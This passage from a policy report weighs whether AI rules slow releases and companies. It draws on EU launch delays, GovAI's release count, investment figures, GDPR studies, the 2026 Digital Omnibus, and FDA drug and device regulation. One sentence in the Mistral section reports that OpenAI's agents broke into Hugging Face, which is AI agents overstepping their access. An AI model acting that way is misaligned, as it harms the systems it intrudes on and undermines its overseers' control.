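American states have gone further to protect smaller developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York now defines large developers by revenue instead of computation. Its threshold is the same as California's, $500 million a year, and neither law is designed to cover small developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Campaigning against the earlier version in 2025, the AI Alliance claimed that the Act would discourage research and slow the growth of AI jobs and investment in New York. That claim is much harder to sustain against the amended law, which spares every company below the revenue threshold from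 its heaviest duties.

A revenue threshold is also flawed, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train one of the most capable models in the world and remain exempt, even though it could afford the assessment better than a company with €50 million to spend on training. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering any developer that earns or spends more than a set amount, and could set that amount high enough to exempt the €50 million developer.

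## Have EU rules slowed AI releases or AI companies in Europe?

EU rules have delayed some AI products in Europe by weeks or months and kept others out indefinitely, but nobody has publicly documented a launch held up by the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. In the known cases, companies and regulators mostly pointed to data protection or competition law. It is harder to tell whether EU rules have held back Europe's own AI companies, because they had far less funding than American ones well before the AI Act, and the best evidence on how a digital law affects start-ups comes from data protection rules, which apply to many more companies than the systemic-risk duties do.

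### Late launches and the laws that companies blamed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies may use personal data, including for training models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open some of their products to rivals. Neither deals with weapons or loss of control, but these two laws account for most of the best-known delays:

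| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | Spring 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | Withheld | GDPR |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | AI Act |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | DMA |
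| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | 2026 | No date as of June 2026 | DMA |

Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google on the EU's behalf, complained that it had not seen the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before a company uses personal data in risky ways. Google launched Bard in the EU about a month later. This is probably the closest Europe has come to delaying a chatbot over a missing risk assessment, though the assessment concerned privacy.

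Apple's explanation for withholding Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, is fairly convincing. According to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*, Apple argued that the European Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data. Europeans can still get Siri AI on Macs and Apple Watches, where the DMA's rules for the iPhone don't apply, which suggests that the law affected the decision. But a Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. He complained that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply.

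Press reports linked OpenAI's delay of its voice mode in the EU to the AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, but this was a weak reason for the delay. The ban covers only workplaces and schools (Taylor Wessing, 2024), and OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October 2024, before the ban took effect in February 2025.

Fortune (2025) listed Sora, Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's features as delayed in Europe, and blamed the "stringent legal landscape" for all of the delays. The list shows that Europeans waited, but it is little help to a legislator deciding which law to change. Relaxing the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, for example, would not have brought Siri AI to iPhones in Europe.

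### A count of 375 releases

The most systematic count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI policy research group. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compares their launch dates, and uses public sources to judge the reason for each delay. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

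GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for some languages. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video seem to have had more trouble than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

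Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording of the law can't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, regulators could shorten some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening any protections.

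The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, when Anthropic's web app arrived 71 days late. European developers could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans, so the delay affected people who used the web app but not start-ups building on the model.

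The weakest part of the study is its judgement about causes. Companies often don't explain delays, and when they do, blaming a regulator is more comfortable than admitting that a product wasn't ready. But this bias would make regulation look more harmful than it is, so it gives no reason to suspect that GovAI missed many delays caused by the AI Act. The study also didn't go through formal peer review.

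Delays have also become less common. GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, and suggests this is because companies now have better compliance departments, more reason to sell everywhere and clearer guidance on data protection. But Euronews (2026), reporting on the study in July, wrote that technology companies were increasingly blaming EU rules for late products. The accounts differ partly because GovAI counts models, not features built on them such as Siri AI, which a company can hold back even when it releases the model on time.

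### Launches since the systemic-risk duties began

The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days later, followed by Google with Gemini 3 in November and Mistral with its 3-series models soon afterwards, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. GovAI's data covers the first ten months of the duties, and no documented delay has emerged since then either.

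These punctual launches are weaker evidence than they appear, and launches in 2027 will be better evidence, because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. Open Future, which campaigns for openness in technology, complained that none of the three developers had published a meaningful summary of its training data, although the Act clearly requires one. Developers that skimp on a summary may also skimp on a risk assessment, which is much harder to write and which outsiders can't see. Some of the launches may therefore show only that companies can release on time when they do little to comply and nobody is checking.

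EU law may also have contributed a little to Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos to vetted partners worldwide, an effect that a comparison of launch dates can't capture. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that EU guidance suggests this kind of limit for reducing systemic risk. Anthropic had strong reasons of its own, though, and in 2026 an American export order took its models away from European customers. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than EU rules.

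### The withdrawal of TikTok Lite's rewards

The EU has enforced a duty to assess risk before launching a feature, but it did so under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to very large platforms. In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers.

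The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April. It suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed whether the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children, and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. In August the company promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the promise. The Commission made these promises legally binding and did not fine TikTok.

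TikTok could launch the programme without prior approval because Article 34 relies on self-assessment. It still lost the programme within weeks, which suggests that a self-assessment duty can have real force when a regulator acts quickly after launch. The case provides little evidence on whether assessments delay releases. TikTok faced questions only after launching, so nobody learned how long a proper assessment would have taken, or whether an honest one would have let the programme go ahead.

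This kind of enforcement also depends on being able to reverse the launch. TikTok could quickly turn off a rewards scheme, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

AI features on large platforms fall under the same article. In January 2026, the Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation into X over its chatbot Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Digital Services Act may therefore matter as much as the AI Act for a chatbot built into a social network.

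### Was Europe already behind?

American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, nearly 14 times the $20.9 billion that European companies attracted, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on the field. Investment grew by 160% that year in the United States and by 7% in Europe, so the ratio must have been below six in 2024. It more than doubled in 2025, the year the AI Act's duties for models began.

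Britain's investment figures make it hard to blame the EU's AI Act for the gap with the United States. The table's figures for 2013 to 2024 are Stanford's totals for 2013 to 2025 minus the 2025 amounts. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last two columns show how many times larger American investment was.

| | 2013–24 | 2025 | US multiple, 2013–24 | US multiple, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
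| United States | 471.4 | 285.9 | – | – |
| China | 119.4 | 12.4 | 4 | 23 |
| Britain | 28.2 | 5.9 | 17 | 48 |
| France and Germany | 24.5 | 8.3 | 19 | 35 |

France and Germany were already far behind the United States before any duty under the AI Act applied. Britain, which has no equivalent law, then lost more ground to the United States than they did. British companies have to follow the Act when they sell in the EU, but so do American ones. China lost even more ground, although Stanford's figures leave out government funds and so understate China's funding.

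In 2025, investors put very large sums into a few American companies. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, almost twice as much as all European AI companies combined. London and Paris had no company of that kind to invest in. This comparison sets one year against a twelve-year average, and a few large deals could change it, but it is hard to argue from these numbers that the AI Act widened the gap.

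Europe's record on models is even worse. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe, one of them British. Its previous edition counted 40 American and three European models for 2024. These counts can't show a trend, because Epoch AI selects the models by hand and keeps adding older ones. According to the new edition, American output fell to 50 in 2025, so the 2024 count must have been revised from 40 to more than 50. But the imbalance clearly existed before August 2025.

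Europe lacks several other things that a model developer needs. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report for the European Commission. A European start-up selling across the continent has to deal with dozens of languages and national markets, while an American one can grow very large selling only in English.

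Talent is a less convincing explanation. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, and the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The United States still has the most in total, but researchers and developers are useful mainly where they have access to computing power.

Draghi reported that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. They reached that value before the AI Act existed, and most of that period was before the GDPR too. Draghi did blame EU technology rules for burdening young companies, but his figures suggest that founders had plenty of reasons to leave even without those rules.

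### What the GDPR did to start-ups and apps

Comparing totals can't separate a law's effect from everything else that happened at the same time. Economists have had more success isolating the GDPR's effects, because it took effect across the EU on one day and they now have years of data from before and after.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that Europe would have followed the American trend without the law and attributes any gap to the GDPR. They estimated that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%, relative to the United States.

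These are large effects, but the comparison probably exaggerates them because investors can move their money. If a fund takes $10 million that it would have put into a company in Munich and gives it to one in Boston, Europe loses $10 million but the measured gap grows by $20 million. American companies with European users also had to obey the GDPR, which narrows the measured gap by making the American trend worse than it would have been. The study covers only the first months, when lawyers were still arguing over what the law meant, so investors may have been waiting for answers and come back later.

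*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper treats the loss of new apps as the greater concern because nobody can predict which apps will become popular, so halving the number launched also removes many successes. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, it estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

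The Play Store is a worldwide market, so it is hard to find a comparison group of apps that the GDPR didn't affect. The study therefore relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, but Google was also raising its technical requirements for apps in 2018. Some of the apps that vanished were abandoned, or made money by collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop. Janssen and colleagues didn't estimate the value of the privacy that people gained.

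Even if both estimates are right, they can't be applied to systemic-risk duties. The GDPR covers a two-person company whose torch app collects email addresses, whereas the Code of Practice's drafters expected the AI Act's heaviest duties to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. The GDPR also restricts advertising based on personal data, which many apps sell. Testing whether a model would help with weapons takes money and time but leaves the business model intact. The GDPR studies therefore probably overstate how many European start-ups a systemic-risk duty would discourage.

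A duty to assess systemic risk could harm companies it doesn't cover. Thousands of companies build on a handful of models, so if the duty kept a leading model out of Europe for months, it would affect all of them, including those too small for the duty to cover. This has not happened so far.

Most of the AI delays that GovAI attributes to regulation happened because companies did not know how the GDPR, which was already several years old, applied to a new technology. The AI Act's terms, such as "systemic risk" and "acceptable", are at least as open to interpretation.

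### Mistral

Mistral is the European developer with the most to lose from rules for advanced models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of companies such as Airbus and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, in asking the Commission to pause the AI Act's rules for high-risk products and general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused. Later that month Mistral agreed to sign the Code of Practice, including the safety chapter, while Meta declined.

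Mistral publicly asked for a delay and then signed up anyway, so it probably sees the rules as a nuisance it can live with. It also had a commercial reason to sign, since its natural customers include European banks and governments that are nervous about American suppliers and like a supplier that follows EU rules. Meta had less of this incentive because it sells very little to such customers.

Mistral's business did not visibly suffer when the AI Act's duties began. A month later, in September 2025, it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, and it released its 3-series models that winter. Open Future gave Mistral slightly more credit than the others for its documentation, which included a section on training data, though it didn't consider the section a meaningful summary. However, OpenAI's round that year was about twenty times larger than Mistral's, and nobody knows how much Mistral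 would have raised without the AI Act.

GovAI's method wouldn't reveal a delay at Mistral. The French company sells everywhere from the first day, so any delay would affect all its markets.

European companies also don't all want the same thing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". Most of its members use models that others have trained, so a dangerous or unreliable model puts their business at risk, while someone else pays to assess it.

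### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The EU eventually postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

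| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring tools | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and several governments had been slow to appoint their regulators. Companies can show that a hiring tool is safe by following the standards, but the two European bodies writing them missed their autumn 2025 deadline and were aiming for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. In the recitals, the legislators acknowledge that these delays made the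 burden on companies "heavier than expected".

This is an official admission that the EU had made compliance more expensive than necessary. The extra expense came from poor preparation, which could happen even with a mild law. A company can't design a product around a standard that doesn't exist yet, so it either waits or spends money on a guess. Companies that started preparing early for August 2026 have paid for work they could have put off, while those that ignored the deadline faced no penalty.

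The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough guidance was available, and no later than December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, IAPP reported. Companies would not have known the actual date until the Commission announced it. The final law sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but create a new risk, because the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

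The Omnibus changed very little for the most advanced models. It amends Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act but none between them, so the articles that define systemic risk and require developers to test for it are unchanged. The delay that Mensch and his fellow signatories got applies to makers of hiring software, but not to Mistral's own models.

One change does affect the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer give a code legal force throughout the EU by formally approving it, and will only publish an assessment of whether it is adequate. According to the recitals, codes also do not create a presumption of conformity, which CSET thought signatories would get. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but a signatory in a dispute with the AI Office now has a slightly weaker defence than it may have expected when it signed.

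The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the job of supervising products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. For the platforms, the assessment under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act will be the starting point, so X should be able to build on that work when it assesses Grok under the AI Act. The office can inspect companies' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

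This could reduce delays, because a company with both a model and a chatbot will deal with one regulator instead of one in Brussels and others in the member states. The effect will depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff. The law requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget negotiations. If the office takes months to answer a question, it can delay a cautious developer even if it never refuses anything.

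## Did prior approval of medicines slow the drug industry?

Prior approval did slow the American drug industry, though probably by less than the policy's best-known critic claimed, and the industry stayed in the United States. Medicines offer the longest record of how requiring a regulator's approval before sale affects an industry, and a White House adviser cited them as a comparison when the administration considered vetting AI models in 2026.

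### What a drug company has to prove

An American company with a promising compound first tests it on animals. It then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results and a plan for trials on people, which the FDA can change or stop. Phase 1 trials are usually done on a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company may not sell the drug until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective for its intended use.

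Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. The proposed American AI Security Act has a similar default. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended this automatic approval, required proof that a drug works, and gave the FDA control over human trials and advertising claims.

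Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to stop companies from selling expensive new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, which caused deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress responded to a safety disaster largely by adding a test of whether medicines work.

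### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning medicines whose single active chemical had never been sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, he estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect to sell more medicine, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number already available. Data from 1948 to 1962 suggested that they close about two-thirds of it:

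*New drugs this year = 0.67 × (drugs that companies want on the market − drugs already there)*

Peltzman's model predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions pharmacies had sold, and how much people had spent on doctors, about two years earlier. It explained 80% of the variation in new drugs before 1962. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole difference.

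One objection is that the number of new drugs was already falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, changes in demand and the stock of existing drugs explain nearly all of that fall, and the model predicts a recovery that never came. But he estimated it from only 15 years of data, which is not much for predicting the next eight.

The model also leaves out how hard it was to discover drugs. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman's estimate of the law's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Researchers might have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and more expensive, and companies might have adopted them without being required to. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers.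 The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that this alone would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs, even if the FDA had done nothing.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

A fall in new drugs would matter little if the missing ones didn't work. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. There was no agreed list of important drugs, but Grabowski and colleagues noted that most academic lists, and at least one of the FDA's own rankings, showed a decline. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20% of sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for 5.5%.

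Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors found out, but they hardly did. The new drugs of 1960–62 did at first sell far less well in hospitals, whose drug committees ought to be harder to fool. After a year they had 5.6% of the hospital market in their categories, compared with 14% outside hospitals. But after four years their share in hospitals had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere, so the hospitals seem to have been slow to adopt good drugs.

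The evidence most favourable to the law comes from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. Peltzman used them to count every drug that might be ineffective or poor value, erring on the side of counting too many. He found 16 among the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among the 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs roughly halved, although this could just about be chance. But if the amendments had removed only doubtful drugs, the number of new drugs would have fallen by a fifth. It fell by three-fifths, so most of the missing drugs probably worked.

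Peltzman estimated that the amendments hurt consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines. That figure leaves out any gain in safety, which he dealt with separately. It also leaves out products that combine existing drugs, which the medical association often criticised. These combinations made up most of the other new products, which fell from about 298 a year to 94, so the law may have removed many poor products that his estimate doesn't count.

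### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from other explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar companies and medical standards. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, as the United States already did, but it didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. If researchers everywhere were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made everyone cautious, British companies should have suffered too.

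The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure of productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If worldwide causes explain a threefold fall in both countries, something else must have halved productivity again in the United States. More detailed calculations suggested that the amendments multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the amendments had probably at least doubled that cost.

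Some evidence from the 1970s supports this. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, British productivity fell by 58% and American productivity by 26%.

The British figures begin in 1960, so the comparison covers only two years before the American law. The main calculation also counts 1962 as a year under the new rules, which probably exaggerates their effect, because Congress didn't pass them until October and the number of new drugs had already fallen steeply by then. But British companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind, so the American rules probably raised their costs too, which would make the estimate too low. The amendments probably still had a large effect, but Peltzman was wrong to be so sure that they explained the whole decline.

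### The drug lag and the end of the queue

The FDA's average approval time rose from about seven months before the amendments to 27 months from 1967 onward, according to rough estimates used by Grabowski and colleagues. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that useful new medicines were reaching patients in Britain before patients in the United States, a difference that became known as the drug lag. The lag was much greater for heart drugs than for antibiotics, presumably because it is easier to prove that an antibiotic works.

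The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, a 1979 article from a think tank that favours deregulation, says the FDA approved none of the new blood-pressure drugs that appeared in Britain between 1963 and 1973. But it credits new managers at the FDA's heart and kidney division with clearing the backlog afterwards. The amendments were still in force, so some of the lag must have come from how the agency ran its reviews.

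Congress tried to shorten the wait for drug reviews in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. No law requires it to meet these deadlines, and if it misses one, the company still can't sell the drug without approval. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency was spending on new drug reviews.

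Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, according to Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and its renewal, with most of that effect coming by 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives longer times, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, but almost the same proportional fall. The FDA sped up approvals while still requiring proof that drugs work, and companies now launch many new medicines in the United States before Europe.

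### Did speed make medicines less safe?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun estimated that faster review gained society $18 billion to $31 billion and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Subtracting the highest cost from the lowest benefit still leaves a gain, though only of $1.4 billion. The life-year estimate of harm is based on withdrawn drugs, so it may miss harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

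Covid vaccines are an extreme example of the value of speed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the opportunity costs of drug regulation, concludes that the vaccines' accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Manufacturers and regulators saved time largely by overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence, while keeping the large final trials.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published less reassuring evidence about deadlines in March 2008. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label. They found such problems with 14% of the drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline and 3% of the other drugs it had approved.

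The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

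The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs belonged in the deadline group. An FDA official said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but Carpenter's group was only 28% of the total. Even a firm link between deadline approvals and later safety problems would not show that haste caused the problems. Reviewers who have doubts about a drug tend to use all the time they have, so the drugs they approve near the deadline may have been riskier from the start.

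Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions cluster before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist when he responded to the 2008 study, so his side also had a stake in the answer.

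Deadlines therefore change when reviewers decide, but nobody has settled whether they lead to worse decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying more on extra staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. This would make sense even if the FDA is right about the data, because extra staff shorten a review without forcing reviewers to rush.

### Long trials and the choice of research

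A regulator can also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin trials on people. A drug that needs six years of trials and review after filing has 14 years of protected sales left, while one that needs 15 years has five. Governments restore some of the lost time, but not always all of it.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this effect in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, using data on cancer trials. Researchers testing a cancer drug have traditionally had to wait to see whether patients taking it live longer. This is fairly quick for patients with advanced cancer, but may take many years for patients with early cancer or healthy people taking a drug to prevent it. Companies run far more trials on advanced cancer than on early cancer or prevention.

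Budish, Roin and Williams found that publicly funded trials favoured short projects less strongly than private ones did, which suggests that companies don't focus on advanced cancer only because it is more urgent or easier to study. For blood cancers, the FDA often accepts changes in the blood or bone marrow as evidence instead of waiting for deaths, and they found that companies were more willing to study patients with longer to live. Patents and impatient investors both contribute to the distortion towards short trials, but a regulator can reduce it by accepting a reliable early measure.

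A count of new drugs can't show this harm. If a company develops a treatment for late-stage cancer instead of a drug to prevent cancer, the count stays the same, but people who would have avoided the disease get it.

### Why the industry stayed in America

A company needs FDA approval to sell a drug in the United States, wherever it discovered the drug. A Swiss company has to meet the same standard as one from New Jersey, and an American company that moved its headquarters to Basel would still need the FDA's approval to sell in its largest market.

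Some of the industry's work did move abroad. Grabowski and colleagues report that, after 1962, a growing share of the drugs discovered in the United States reached patients in Britain first, or only there. By the 1970s American companies were also doing much more of their research in Britain and other countries. Legal obstacles to exporting drugs that the FDA was still reviewing probably encouraged companies to manufacture abroad. However, the FDA had traditionally refused to accept foreign trials as proof, so foreign companies had to repeat them in the United States.

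The economist David Schwartzman estimated that the pre-tax return on drug research also fell, from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. Smaller American firms in particular gave up developing new drugs. A small firm may have only one or two products over which to spread the cost of trials and failures.

The United States nevertheless remained the centre of the industry because it had other advantages. It has the largest market for medicines, and companies can usually charge more there than in countries where the government negotiates the price. In 1961 Britain's health ministry gained the power to negotiate prices for best-selling patented drugs, so a company moving there to escape the FDA would have faced price negotiations instead. The American government also spends heavily on basic medical research, which supplies companies with ideas and trained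 scientists.

Prior approval may have harmed the American drug industry despite its success, just as filing may have harmed Chinese AI despite its boom. Without the 1962 amendments, the American industry might have produced more drugs and kept more small companies. But the amendments made research much less productive and the country still kept its industry, so a fall in research productivity is not enough to predict that a country will lose its industry.

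### What carries over to AI

The EU's rules for advanced models, like the FDA's for medicines, apply to everyone who sells in the market they cover, so they give developers little reason to move. The 1962 amendments are much stricter, because the EU requires developers to assess dangers but not to prove that a model is useful. The older American law, which dealt only with safety, is a closer comparison, and companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year under it. Studies of the amendments measure the effect of adding proof of effectiveness, official control of trials and an open-ended wait to an existing safety check, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of the safety check itself.

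Peltzman's main reason for trusting the market is much weaker for AI. The doubtful drugs in his sample lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year after the first, because the doctors and patients who used them could see that they didn't work. A criminal who breaks into a hospital with a model's help has no reason to stop using the model, so this kind of harm won't reduce its sales.

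However, FDA-style approval would hurt an AI developer much more than a drug company, unless the developer's rivals had to wait as well. A drug company that waits 10 months for the FDA can then sell the drug for years, with a patent to keep copies off the market. A leading AI model may stay ahead for only about seven weeks, and no patent stops a rival from training one that does the same things. A 10-month review could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

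Officials would also struggle to decide what counts as a pass. Drug reviewers can ask whether patients lived longer or had fewer heart attacks, and they have decades of experience with such trials. The biology trial with novices showed that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real harm from AI, and laboratory studies take too long to repeat for every model. If a regulator required laboratory studies anyway, developers would probably favour small updates that don't need a new study over models with new abilities. The blood-cancer trials suggest it would be better to find quick tests that predict real harm and check them against slower studies from time to time.

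User fees would be easier to copy, and could pay for more testers in Brussels and Washington. The FDA's experience suggests that money and target dates can greatly shorten a queue without changing the standard. But the FDA could hire people who already knew how to read a clinical trial, and people who can evaluate a frontier model are much scarcer.

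## What do medical device and aircraft certification show about lighter checks?

American regulators of medical devices and aircraft check less than drug regulators do. The FDA checks devices more strictly when they pose more risk, and the aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Current AI rules are closer to these arrangements than to drug approval, because they exempt weaker models and rely heavily on self-assessment. Lighter checks on familiar devices led to many more new products, with little clear harm to patients. But weak oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

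### Three classes of device

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes, and it can move a type of device to a lower class once its risks are better understood.

| Class | Example | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Ventilator tubing | Register the company's facility | Not given |
| II, moderate risk | Soft contact lenses | Show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
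| III, high risk | Coronary stents | Get full approval, with clinical evidence | $75 million |

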